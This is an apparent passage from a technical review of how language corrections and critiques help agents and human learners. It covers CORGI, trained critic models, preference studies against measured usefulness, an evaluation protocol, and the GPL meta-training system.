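A correct answer can also score 0.0. This happened when a worker wrote "well done, perfect!" about one attempt and CORGI wrote "you nailed it!", which means the same thing. A high score for a wrong correction would be worse for an agent. "Turn slightly later" and "turn slightly earlier" share most of their words, and language models tend to give opposites similar vectors, so one could get a high similarity score when the other is correct.

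### From yes/no labels to critiques

When the learner is a program, researchers can show it a correction and run it again. They first used language models for a simpler task, labeling an agent's steps as helpful or unhelpful. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 text descriptions of 20-step segments of an agent's attempts and asked which steps had helped. They trained a much smaller model to predict these labels, then trained the agent to imitate the steps that this model labeled helpful.

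This raised the agent's success rate in a simulated kitchen from 62.6% to 64.1%, and to 74.6% after the agent had also practised in the test kitchens. When GPT-4 instead chose actions for the agent to imitate, under the same limit on output text, the agent reached only 56.0%. Judging a step was apparently easier for GPT-4 than choosing one. The small model reproduced GPT-4's labels well in the kitchen but poorly in a street navigation task. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that explained its labels, but they left it to future work to train one that suggested improvements, which would have been corrections.

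A year later, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, trained a critic to make such suggestions. An agent proposes several actions, and the critic assesses whether each one contributes to the task, is possible and is efficient, then grades it and suggests a revision. GPT-4 wrote the training examples with access to an expert trajectory, and the researchers kept only critiques from attempts that succeeded. Once trained, the critic no longer needs an expert trajectory, whereas CORGI needs one every time.

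These are the agent's average scores across online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game:

| Who criticised the agent's actions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.7 |
| The agent itself | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 32.3 |
| The trained critic | 61.4 |

The agent did worse with its own critiques than with none. Tayal and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of self-critique, because a critic that shares the agent's blind spots can't detect the mistakes they cause.

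The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative about general ability, because the trained critic, unlike GPT-4o, had learned from these three environments. According to the paper, the training tasks for science also came from the science benchmark's test set, which could have inflated that result. But the trained critic had a large lead in online shopping too, at 56.8 against GPT-4o's 17.8.

A critic that tells the agent exactly what to do is close to solving the task itself. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) prevented this by training critics to identify a coding agent's errors and give general guidance without writing commands. The critic comments every 5 or 10 steps. A critic with 4 billion parameters raised the solve rates of six larger coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points on a set of 500 real software problems.

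Gandhi and colleagues first trained their critics to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. In a sample, only 29% of the trained critics' critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Claude's. Another 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. The critics seem to have learned Claude's style more reliably than its ability to identify problems. The researchers then had the critics write 10 critiques at each point, asked a language model to choose the best and the worst, and trained the critics to prefer the best. This improved the agents by a further 0.6 to 5.0 points.

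### Training critics on what happens next

Instead of judging the critique itself, researchers can reward a critic when the revised answer is better. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, do this with a measure close to the objective that CORGI could not use. After a critique c of a first answer y₀, the model that wrote the answer produces M revisions, y₁ to y_M. The critique's utility is:

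CU(c) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ PS(yⱼ, y₀)

The preference score PS is 1 if a judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the first answer. If three of five revisions are better, one is a tie and one is worse, the utility is 3.5/5, or 0.7. This utility needs no expert because it compares the two attempts with each other, unlike CORGI's objective, which compares both with an expert's.

Training on this reward raised the average utility of five critics from 70.7% to 81.0%. Training the same critics on a judge's preferences between critiques raised it to only 73.3%. So a critique that a judge prefers doesn't necessarily lead to a better revision.

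Two other papers support training on outcomes. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic both for judging an answer correctly and for improving it, and reports that imitation training alone was not enough. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic of computer programs on single rounds of feedback, but the share of problems solved rose from 11.76% after one round to 15.15% after three.

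Rewarding outcomes has its own weakness, because a model may improve its answer on a second try whatever the critique says. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this with controls similar to CORGI's swaps. A language model revised pieces of writing that had scored an average of 72.33 out of 100:

| Feedback on the first draft | Change in score |
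|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| The matching critique | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement would therefore have happened without any critique. To avoid rewarding the critic for that part, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues give a judge the draft, the critique and the revision together. The judge checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved. The matching critiques in the table come from a critic with 8 billion weights trained on this reward. A critic rewarded only for better revisions scored +2.11, and a prompted critic with 120 billion weights scored +1.49. All these scores depend on language models as judges, but when the researchers checked the critic's training reward with another company's model, it selected the same best critique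 for 89.5% of prompts.

The usefulness of a critique also depends on which model receives it. A judge rated critiques from larger critics more highly, but these did little on average to improve the revisions. Larger writers improved more than smaller ones when given the same critiques. A writer trained on its own successful revisions gained 3.63 points with a critic tailored to it and 2.29 with a critic tailored to a smaller model.

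A critic can be worse at the task than the agent it helps. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems wrote critiques that helped a model that solved about 72%. The paper also suggests that a good critique can help with different first answers to the same problem. If so, part of its value comes from information about the problem rather than the attempt, which fits CORGI's results for drawing.

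### How benchmarks score critiques

Older benchmarks ask a critic whether an answer is correct and treat the critique as good if the verdict is right. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people check critiques from one such benchmark, CriticBench:

| People's rating | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

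People considered 30.1% of the critiques poor. The benchmark would have accepted nearly nine in ten of these, or 26.0% of all critiques. A critic can correctly guess that an answer is wrong without finding the mistake.

RealCritic instead asks the critic to correct the answer and scores the result, using mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known solutions. Tang and colleagues compared models from 2024 and found that only OpenAI's o1-mini improved its own answers by criticising them. A model can ignore the first answer and solve the problem from scratch, so the score may reflect its ability to solve problems rather than to critique answers. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to reduce this.

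*EnGRICH* (2026) tests critiques in two ways. It compares them with human critiques, but similarity doesn't fully show whether a critique is usable, so it also gives them to separate, frozen language models and measures whether those models' answers improve. Using a separate model makes it harder for the critic to make up for a weak critique by producing a new solution itself. But the procedure also samples several answers and selects among them, so some of the improvement may not come from the critique.

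A correction that people approve of may still not help a robot. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), people watched 50 failed attempts and checked the correction that a model had generated for each. The corrections identified the cause of the failure in 44 cases, and all 50 were possible to carry out. Yet for most of the robot policies in the study, adding a correction rescued fewer failed attempts than letting the robot try again without one.

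## Asking people which corrections are better, and testing whether they help

CORGI's perplexity and similarity scores compare sentences with other sentences without involving a learner, so Srivastava and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In one, raters chose the corrections they thought would help a student. In the other, people practised drawing with CORGI's corrections. Both studies concern human learners, so neither is direct evidence about agents. But anyone evaluating corrections for an agent faces the same choice between asking for opinions and measuring results.

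### How the preference study worked

Each rater saw a student's trajectory beside the expert's, with three corrections in random order, and answered the question "Which feedback do you think is most helpful to provide to the student?" Two of the corrections were random ones from the same kind of task. The third depended on the condition:

- CORGI's correction of this attempt
- A worker's correction of this attempt
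- A worker's correction of the most similar attempt in the training data (the "nearest neighbor")
- Another random correction, which raters should pick a third of the time

Fifteen raters took part in each of the four conditions for each of the three tasks. Each rater made 10 choices, for a total of 1,800 ratings.

Raters picked CORGI's corrections significantly more often than the random control in all three tasks. CORGI also did better than the nearest-neighbor corrections in drawing and steering. In steering, it did significantly better than the workers' corrections of the same attempt.

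This design can't fully separate good content from good wording. The random corrections probably came from workers, so CORGI's sentence would often have been the only machine-written one of the three. A rater who liked tidy sentences could pick it without looking at the trajectories. A correction that CORGI generated for a different student would have been a useful control, because it would have the same style but the wrong content.

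Srivastava and colleagues also had raters choose directly between two corrections:

| Task | Chose CORGI over the nearest-neighbor correction | Chose CORGI over the worker's correction of the same attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 74% ± 4.1 * | 58% ± 5.6 |
| Steering | 59% ± 3.7 * | 60% ± 3.3 * |
| Movement | 54% ± 3.1 | 45% ± 2.5 |

An asterisk marks a result that differs significantly from 50% after adjusting for multiple tests. Raters significantly preferred CORGI's corrections to human-written ones only in steering. The result for drawing was similar, at 58%, but had a wider margin of error. For movement, raters leaned towards the human corrections, though not significantly.

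### Why raters sometimes preferred machine text

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that raters respond to clarity, constructiveness and tone as well as accuracy. CORGI's sentences were often concise and formal, while the workers' sentences varied more.

The direct comparisons allow a rough test of this explanation. Workers wrote both of the corrections that CORGI's were compared with, one for the same attempt and one for a different attempt, so the two should be similar in style and differ mainly in how well they fit. If raters cared about fit, CORGI should win less often against the correction written for the same attempt. It did in drawing, where its share fell from 74% to 58%, and in movement, where it fell from 54% to 45%. In steering, the parking task, its share was 59% against one and 60% against the other. Raters there apparently didn't favor human corrections written for the attempt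 they were judging, so wording probably explains most of CORGI's advantage in that task. Parking mistakes may instead be so alike that a correction of one attempt fits another.

The worker-written steering correction that raters most often passed over was "right hand down, route south". For the same attempt, CORGI wrote "glide gracefully to the left". CORGI's version is easier to read but imprecise, and the two corrections seem to send the vehicle in different directions. We can't tell from the vote which one would have parked the vehicle.

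Researchers can ask people why they prefer a text. Yu and colleagues had people who evaluated critiques choose their main reason from accuracy, thoroughness, clarity and constructive suggestions. People may not know their own reasons, but their answers would at least show whether they believed they were judging accuracy.

Later studies suggest that specificity matters too. Lee, Saiki and colleagues (2026), in *ViSTAR*, had 16 basketball players rank three comments on each of five moves without knowing their source. A system that combined motion analysis with a language model took 41.2% of first places, a simpler version took 30.0%, and a real coach took 28.8%. The coach still came first on one of the five moves. One player remarked that coaches tend to give general advice such as "focus on timing", whereas the system gave details such as "shift your weight to the right foot". (The published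 second and third places contain an error, since the coach's rankings add up to 71 and the simpler system's to 89, when both should be 80.)

The effort people put into writing feedback also varies. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), 61.25% of students in one comparison preferred feedback from a small language model, 23.75% preferred human feedback and 15% preferred feedback from a large language model. In a course with seven respondents, however, all seven preferred feedback from an instructor who had spent a lot of time tailoring it to each student. Seven people are very few, but the result illustrates that "human feedback" can mean careful advice from a teacher as well as the hurried sentences from crowdworkers that CORGI's raters compared with its feedback.

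Which feedback people prefer also depends on what they are asked. In *SlideItRight* (2025), 87.5% of participants found AI feedback actionable, compared with 68.2% for human feedback, but human feedback scored higher on ease of understanding and reliability.

CORGI's raters could all see the expert's trajectory, and none of them had to carry out a correction. To save money, Srivastava and colleagues also limited the study to familiar alphabets, vehicles and activities, so the preference results don't cover the new tasks, where CORGI's perplexity scores were much worse.

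### Testing the corrections on people who were drawing

For the learning test, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 60 people and gave them three attempts to match a hidden expert drawing of a character. After an attempt, people saw a score based on how far their drawing was from the expert's. One group also received CORGI's corrections, another received random corrections of drawings, and a third received none. The researchers later added a group of 20 who saw a visual overlay on the drawing canvas instead of corrections.

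| Group (20 people each) | Change in score from first to third drawing |
|---|---|
| CORGI's corrections | +1.84 ± 0.70 |
| Random corrections | −0.17 ± 1.16 |
| No corrections | −0.20 ± 1.01 |
| Visual overlay | +0.39 ± 0.48 |

The group that received random corrections did no better than the group that received none, so simply receiving a sentence about drawing didn't help.

The evidence that CORGI's corrections help is suggestive but weak. The p-value was below 0.1 but above the usual threshold of 0.05. The average gains differed by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). If the true effect is that large, a comparison of two groups of 20 has only a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level. About 60 people per group would raise the chance to 80%.

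About 70% of the corrections in this test were about size, split evenly between making the drawing larger and making it smaller. Another 13% were about line sharpness and 10% about straightness. A short script that compares the heights of two drawings could write the size corrections, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a trained language model.

The study had no group that received workers' corrections, so it doesn't show whether CORGI teaches better than people do. Raters significantly preferred CORGI's corrections to human ones only in the steering task, and the learning test used drawing.

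On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlay group scored about 10 points higher overall than the group with CORGI's corrections, but it improved by only 0.39 points. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people with an overlay can do well immediately, while people can remember advice in words for longer. The first part is plausible, and it also means that the overlay group had less room to improve. The study didn't test the second part, which would require everyone to draw again without help, ideally some days later. The difference between the two gains is also small compared with their margins of error.

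Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in basketball. Their players practised either by reviewing their own recordings or with augmented-reality coaching, which combined a 3D model of the move with written advice phrased like speech. The coached players' joints were off by an average of 10.8 degrees in the first trial and 11.3 in the second, compared with 15.0 and 14.6 for players who used only recordings. Coaching made players more accurate from the start, but the coached players didn't improve between trials. The test also didn't separate the effect of the words from that of the 3D model.

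A badminton study found a stronger result for specific guidance. In *High-resolution tactile observation makes hidden racket-control mechanisms learnable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used a glove with 864 sensors to measure how players grip the racket. They gave 12 people personal guidance on controlling their hand forces and coordinating them with their movements, and told another 12 only their skill level. After 10 minutes of practice, expert ratings on a four-level scale had risen by 0.72 levels with guidance and 0.05 without it. The comparison resembles one between a correction and a bare reward. But no group received guidance meant for someone else, so some of the benefit may have come from general badminton advice.

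### Preferred, accurate and useful

These studies measure three different things:

| Measure | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which correction do people choose? | Show people several and have them vote |
| Accuracy | Did the attempt have this fault, and is the proposed change right? | Check the correction against the trajectory and the goal |
| Usefulness | Does the learner do better because of the correction? | Give it to the learner and compare the next attempt with a control |

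Suppose that in the block-pushing task, the gripper has left the red block to the left of the pink one, but its target is to the right. "Nice try, now guide the block gently to the left" is friendly and clear, but wrong. "The red block is 6 centimetres short of its target" is accurate, but it won't help a policy that can't use distances. "Further right, past the pink block" is accurate and may help if the policy can find the pink block. A correction's usefulness therefore depends on the learner as well as the correction, as Kim and colleagues found for critiques of writing.

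*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured preference and usefulness for both people and an agent. The study gave 126 people step-by-step plans for answering mathematics and trivia questions. They first voted for one of two plans, then followed one that the researchers assigned at random. In total, they cast 5,584 votes and used plans 4,388 times. An agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also followed the plans. A plan is closer to an instruction than to a correction, but the study's design would work equally well for corrections.

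The table gives the percentage of questions on which each signal picked the more useful plan. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Signal | More useful to people: mathematics | More useful to people: trivia | More useful to the agent: mathematics | More useful to the agent: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's votes | 52.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o's judgement | 58.7 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Six reward models | 51.3 to 60.0 | 50.7 to 53.3 | 38.7 to 43.3 | 34.7 to 42.7 |
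| What helped the agent | 57.3 | 62.7 | – | – |

People's votes barely predicted which plans would help, even when they used the plans themselves. On average, they did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen. All six reward models did worse than guessing at predicting which plan would help the agent, so using one to select text for that agent would have favored the less useful plan. How much a plan helped the agent only modestly predicted how much it helped people, so CORGI's success with human learners may not carry over to agents.

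People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, but in mathematics, having fewer steps had no significant link to success. In one case, every voter chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with an unnecessary final step, "round the answer". Accuracy wasn't enough to make a plan helpful either. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures on unhelpful plans, they found that both people and the agent failed mostly by carrying out a valid step badly.

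*A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) found much the same for memory aids for learning vocabulary. Students' opinions about which aid was more helpful matched which one helped them learn more at rates of only 0.507 and 0.407, depending on how the researchers asked. Guessing would again give 0.5.

### Ratings of human and AI feedback beside learning results

Several studies from 2026 compare human and AI feedback on more than one measure. Most are about schoolwork rather than movement, but they show how often ratings of feedback don't match its results.

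In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 197 students practise with either AI feedback or comments educators had written in advance. On a five-point scale, students rated the AI feedback higher for specificity (4.28 against 3.78) and clarity (4.68 against 4.48), but almost the same for correctness (4.02 against 4.00). Both groups learned, and their final test scores didn't differ significantly. The two kinds of feedback differed in more than wording, because the AI feedback responded to each student's answer and came with a relevant slide and optional narration.

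The absence of a significant difference doesn't establish that the learning was "equivalent", the word in the paper's title, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. Liu and Shi (2026) handled this better in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.35 standard deviations would count as equivalence, then tested for it with 287 students who revised an essay. Compared with a group that got no substantive feedback, AI feedback improved the essays by 0.60 standard deviations and a teacher's feedback by 0.59, and the two met the test for equivalence. Students found the teacher's feedback more motivating. The students only revised the same drafts, though, so the study doesn't show that they wrote better on a new topic.

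In *FaciliTrain* (2026), people practised leading group discussions with or without AI feedback. Nearly everyone preferred having the feedback, including people who had criticised its accuracy, but measured performance was about the same in both groups. The review *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* found no significant difference in technical skill between trainees coached by automated systems and those taught by human experts. Only three trials qualified for the review, and their results varied too much to conclude that the two methods are equally good.

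People also respond differently depending on where they think feedback comes from. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 people feedback from the same language model while they learned to program graphics, but told some that it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed this spent longer on the task than people who waited just as long for feedback they knew came from AI, although the difference did not meet the study's stricter threshold for significance. But 46% of those told the feedback came from a human didn't believe it, and they wrote simpler programs than people who knew they were getting AI feedback.

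Yu (2026), in *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, gave 52 advanced students of Chinese identical comments on an essay. Those who thought a teacher had written the comments rated them slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Those who thought an AI had written them made significantly more changes to the essay. More changes don't necessarily make an essay better, so the number of changes measures how people respond to feedback, not how useful it is.

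Researchers should hide the source of each correction from the people rating it, because raters' feelings about the teacher can affect their ratings. Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't eliminate bias. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models that received feedback on an answer made more improvements to its content, but a model that judged pairs of answers was biased towards changes in style.

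### A protocol for corrections meant for an agent

Researchers can restore an agent to the same state and try many corrections of the same attempt, and the following protocol takes advantage of this.

1. **Freeze the agent's weights and save the starting state of each failed attempt.** Include new tasks as well as familiar ones, and report them separately.

2. **Compare the correction with several controls.** Let the agent retry with no feedback, with only the message that it failed, with a correction of a different failed attempt at the same task, and with the matching correction. Include corrections that people wrote with care. In *Seq@K* (2026), a bare failure message repaired about as many unmet requirements on one benchmark as independent retries did, and so did critiques by a model that couldn't see the grading criteria. Critiques by a model that could see them repaired many more. Record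 what the critic knew, therefore, and check that it isn't simply passing on the answer.

3. **Separate the benefit of the matching correction into two parts.** If S is the agent's success rate on the retry, then:

   S(matching) − S(none) = [S(matching) − S(mismatched)] + [S(mismatched) − S(none)]

The first bracket is the benefit of addressing this particular attempt, and the second is the benefit of receiving any correction for the task. For example, if the success rates are 50% with the matching correction, 36% with a mismatched one and 30% with none, the total benefit is 20 percentage points, of which 14 come from addressing the particular attempt. Every condition should have the same number of retries and the same time limit.

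4. **Check accuracy before anyone sees the retry.** Have people who don't know the source of a correction judge whether the fault is real, whether it matters and whether the proposed change goes in the right direction. Tang and colleagues gave their checkers a list of specific failures to look for. If you also want preferences, collect them from other raters.

5. **Record whether the agent followed the correction**, as Kim and colleagues did. If the agent moved the block right as advised and still failed, the correction was probably wrong or incomplete. If it didn't move the block right, the agent may not have understood a perfectly good correction.

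6. **Include the best correction you can produce.** This shows how much of the remaining error is the agent's. In *Agentic Music Post-Production* (2026), an AI system adjusted the sound of music tracks in response to a critic. Even verbal advice based on the correct answer left an error of at least 1.78, whereas fitting the settings directly to the correct answer reduced it to 0.90. Better verbal advice would have been little help to that system, which struggled to turn words into settings.

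7. **Count the attempts that get worse.** With an untrained critic, only 42 to 52% of the corrections in *Agentic Music Post-Production* improved the result, and the average error went up. An average can also hide harm when a few large improvements outweigh many small failures. Report how many attempts the correction rescued, how many it left unchanged and how many it made worse. For tasks with several requirements, check whether the agent broke any that it had met before.

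8. **Take the correction away.** If the aim is for the agent to learn, test it again after training without the sentence, both from the same starting states and from new ones. Otherwise, a correction may act like the overlay in the drawing test and raise performance only while it is present.

9. **Repeat the test with another agent.** The downstream test in *EnGRICH* uses two models from different developers. A correction that helps only one agent may still be worth having, but it shouldn't count as generally better.

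10. **Plan the number of attempts in advance.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 50%, a study needs about 390 independent attempts per condition. Comparing conditions on the same saved failures can reduce this number. Many retries of a single failure don't count as many independent attempts. To show that generated corrections are as good as human ones, set a margin for equivalence in advance, as Liu and Shi did.

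## Giving the correction to the policy as an input

The most direct way to use a correction is to give it to the agent's policy as an input before the next attempt. But an untrained neural network can't interpret "move a little left", so it has to train on many other tasks before a correction can help it with a new one.

Co-Reyes and colleagues built the founding system of this kind, guided policies with language (GPL). GPL's weights are fixed after training, so any later improvement on a new task comes only from changes in its input.

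### What the policy receives

GPL consists of three small neural networks:

1. The instruction module turns the words of the instruction into a vector, z_im.
2. The correction module reads each past correction c together with the trajectory τ that it refers to, and turns each pair into a vector. It then averages these vectors into one, z_cm.
3. The policy module receives the current state, z_im and z_cm, and gives each possible action a probability.

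After n corrections, the average is:

z_cm = (1/n) Σⱼ MLP(CNN(τⱼ), CNN(cⱼ))

GPL uses one convolutional network (CNN) for trajectories and another for sentences, each of which processes its sequence a few items at a time. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain neural network, combines their outputs.

GPL pairs each correction with its trajectory because "move a little left" is relative to where the block ended up on that attempt. Averaging the corrections keeps the input the same size however many there are, so the agent can receive more of them than it did in training. But averaging discards their order, and the newest of five corrections makes up only a fifth of the average.

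In the task with several rooms, GPL keeps only every 25th state of a 100-step trajectory, and its networks reduce the trajectory to four numbers and each correction to another four. This is enough for scripted corrections with a small vocabulary but probably not for corrections that people word freely.

### How meta-training works

During meta-training, the policy practices using corrections. Each training task has a near-optimal expert, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward. These rewards are much more informative than a reward of 1 for success. In the rooms task, for example, the expert earns 100 points for each new subgoal and loses a little for every step it spends far from the next one.

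GPL then goes through the following steps for each task:

1. The policy attempts the task with only the instruction.
2. A script examines the trajectory and writes a correction.
3. The expert labels every state the policy visited with the action it would have taken there.
4. The system stores these labels, along with the instruction and any corrections and trajectories that the policy had as input during the attempt.
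5. The policy tries again with the new correction in its input, and the cycle repeats for up to five corrections.

After going through all the tasks, the system trains the policy on everything it has stored. Training maximises the sum of log π(a* | s, L, τ, c), where a* is the expert's action, s is the state, L is the instruction, and τ and c are the past trajectories and corrections. The retrained policy then makes new attempts, which usually contain different mistakes, and the system adds these attempts to the data. This is a variant of DAgger, an imitation-learning method in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches.

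The policy learns to use the words in a correction without being given their meanings, because the expert has information that the policy lacks. For example, the agent may be facing closed doors with the instruction to move a green triangle. The expert goes to the blue door in one training task and to the red door in another. The view and the instruction can be the same in both tasks, so the policy can predict the expert's action only by using the correction.

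This phase needs a lot of data. Co-Reyes and colleagues used 51,000 corrections for the rooms task and 33,750 for block-pushing. At one minute per correction, people would need 850 hours to write the rooms corrections, which would cost about $12,000 at the hourly rate that Srivastava and colleagues paid. Timing may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the writers would have to comment on new attempts after each of six rounds of retraining.

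To learn a new task, the agent needs only an instruction, a few attempts and a correction after each attempt. It needs no reward or expert, but the feedback provider still has to know what the agent should have done.

### The rooms task

The agent has to carry an object from one room to another in a six-room building. Each room has a door of a different colour, and the agent sees only a 7-by-7 area around itself and can't see through walls or closed doors. The instruction "Move green triangle to green square" leaves out the two facts the agent therefore needs most, the locations of the triangle and the square.

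The script divides this task into five subgoals: enter the blue room, pick up the triangle, leave the room, enter the purple room and carry the triangle to the green square. After each attempt, it gives the first uncompleted subgoal as the correction. If the agent starts by walking into the grey room, the correction is "enter the blue room". If it then fetches the triangle but takes it to the wrong room, the next correction is "enter the purple room".

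Co-Reyes and colleagues tested GPL on tasks whose complete list of subgoals had not appeared in training. The table also includes block-pushing, where the score is the fraction by which the agent reduced the block's distance from the target.

| Corrections received | Rooms: average share of subgoals completed | Blocks: average share of distance eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
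| 2 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| None, but told everything at the start | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The first correction helps the most in the rooms task. Once the agent has been told which room to enter, it can see the triangle, and the instruction already includes picking it up. Two corrections would be enough to name both rooms, but the agent completes only 65% of the subgoals after two, so most of the later improvement probably comes from better use of information the agent could already have had. In one failed attempt, the agent received its fourth correction, "go to the green goal", but did not pick up the ball it was supposed to take there.

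An agent that received all five subgoals at the start completed 73% of them, and GPL surpassed this after four corrections. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that a single correction is easier to connect to a change in behavior than a long list of instructions. But GPL received its earlier attempts as input and the fully informed agent did not, so the comparison doesn't show how well the fully informed agent would have done with the same history.

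### Block-pushing and the comparison with reinforcement learning

In block-pushing, the instruction names the block to move and an obstacle near the target, so the agent gets about two-thirds of the way without any corrections. The script then chooses at random among directional corrections, relational corrections and the name of the right block. After five corrections, the agent scores close to one that is given the target's exact coordinates.

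Further corrections don't always help. In one case, the agent had nearly solved the task after two corrections. The next two told it to go near the green block, and it changed its route so that the green block was in the way.

Co-Reyes and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each new task by reinforcement learning, using the task's reward. These policies needed more than 1,000 attempts to do as well as GPL with at most five, although they eventually did better. A policy pretrained on the training tasks learned faster but still needed more than 1,000 attempts.

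This comparison counts only the attempts on the new task. GPL's training also required an expert for each of the 1,700 rooms tasks. If each expert needed about 1,000 attempts, training the experts took about 1.7 million, and GPL would have to be used on roughly 1,700 new tasks to save that many. So many attempts may be acceptable in a fast simulator, but they would be impractical on a real robot.

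### Which parts of the input matter

Co-Reyes and colleagues removed parts of GPL's input and tried other kinds of corrections, all in the rooms task:

| What the agent received | Share of subgoals completed after five corrections |
|---|---|
| Everything, with subgoals as corrections | 0.82 |
| No instruction | 0.79 |
| No past trajectories | 0.77 |
| Only the latest correction | 0.63 |
| Directions, such as "goal room is southwest" | 0.56 |
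| Yes/no remarks, such as "you are in the wrong room" | 0.09 |

Removing the instruction makes little difference because the corrections contain most of the same information. Removing earlier corrections hurts performance the most. The agent has to repeat the whole task on each attempt, so "enter the purple room" doesn't help if it has lost the earlier information that the triangle is in the blue room. Without earlier corrections, the agent's score fell from 0.49 after the first correction to 0.44 after the second.

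The yes/no remarks contain some information, since an agent could search the rooms one by one and use the remarks to rule out the wrong ones. GPL didn't learn to do this, probably because its experts already knew where everything was, so the policy had no examples of searching to imitate.

The small effect of removing past trajectories is more surprising, because using the previous attempt to interpret each correction was a main reason for GPL's design. "Enter the blue room" means the same thing whatever the agent did before, so in this task a correction works much like a new instruction. "Move a little left" depends far more on the previous attempt, but the researchers didn't test removing trajectories on block-pushing. The results show that GPL can follow a series of short instructions, but are weaker evidence that it can interpret comments on its own behavior.

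### From a fixed grammar to varied wording

Co-Reyes and colleagues call their script's corrections "fake language". The script always had access to the right answer and used the same few phrases. GPL was not trained on phrases a person might use, such as "try the other door" or "not that one".

Later researchers gave the policy a language model that already represented the meaning of ordinary sentences. McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Is Feedback All You Need?*, used such a model, with its weights frozen, to turn feedback into vectors. They trained agents on recordings of random behavior in a simple grid world. A program added a message whenever the agent in a recording completed a subgoal or broke a rule of the world, for example by trying to walk through an obstacle. The feedback improved the trained agents' performance in new situations, such as when the goal was a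 yellow box and they had seen yellow keys and green boxes in training but no yellow boxes. In some cases it helped even when the agents received it only during training.

*Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether varied wording helps. The agents received feedback at each step in four simulated environments, including household tasks and a robot arm. A program compared the agent's actions with an expert's and used templates to comment on the last action ("You have gone to the wrong direction") and to give advice on the next one. GPT-4 then rewrote the templates in many ways.

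| Language during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.95% |
| Comments and advice from fixed templates | 47.81% |
| The same content in varied wording | 57.95% |

Varying the wording of the feedback helped about as much as adding feedback at all. During testing, GPT-4 acted as the teacher and decided when to comment and how to phrase it, so agents trained only on templates had to handle unfamiliar sentences. This is a relevant test because people's wording varies too. But GPT-4 could see the exact state of the simulator and the program's comparison with the expert, which most human teachers could not. The advice on the next action is also closer to a running instruction than to a correction.

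### Corrections typed by people

Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, provide much better evidence about real human language. They asked 35 people with no background in robotics research or engineering to teach simulated robots by typing whatever they liked. The study covered 78 tasks and five kinds of robot, including a robot dog and an arm with a three-fingered hand. The language model PaLM 2 answered each message with a short program, which a controller turned into movement. The person watched the result and typed another message, for up to seven rounds, then marked the session as a success or failure.

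The researchers trained the model on 299 successful sessions and on paraphrases of people's messages. They compared two methods:

- *Skip* trains the model to go straight to the program that finally worked.
- *Rollouts* trains it to predict the rest of the conversation, including what the person will say. In use, the model imagines eight ways the conversation could continue, chooses the shortest one that ends in success and sends the first program from it.

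People then taught the robots 27 tasks that were not in the training data, without knowing which model they were using:

| Model | Success on the first message | Success after further messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaLM 2 | 17.5% | 21.9% | 39.4% |
| Skip | 41.7% | 17.8% | 59.4% |
| Rollouts | 34.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

The total rose by 26.9 percentage points with Rollouts, of which 17.3 came from better first answers and 9.6 from sessions that needed further messages. The original model recovered from a failed first answer in 27% of cases (21.9 out of the 82.5% of sessions where the first answer failed), compared with 31% for Skip and 48% for Rollouts. Training on the whole conversation therefore seems to have taught the model to use corrections, while training on the final program mainly reduced how many it needed. Successful sessions with Rollouts averaged 1.9 messages,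 including the first instruction, compared with 2.4 for the original model.

The skill also transferred to two robots held out of training, where Rollouts increased success by 31.5 points. On real robots, it raised the average success rate over eight tasks from 53.8% to 75%, though with only four or five trials per task.

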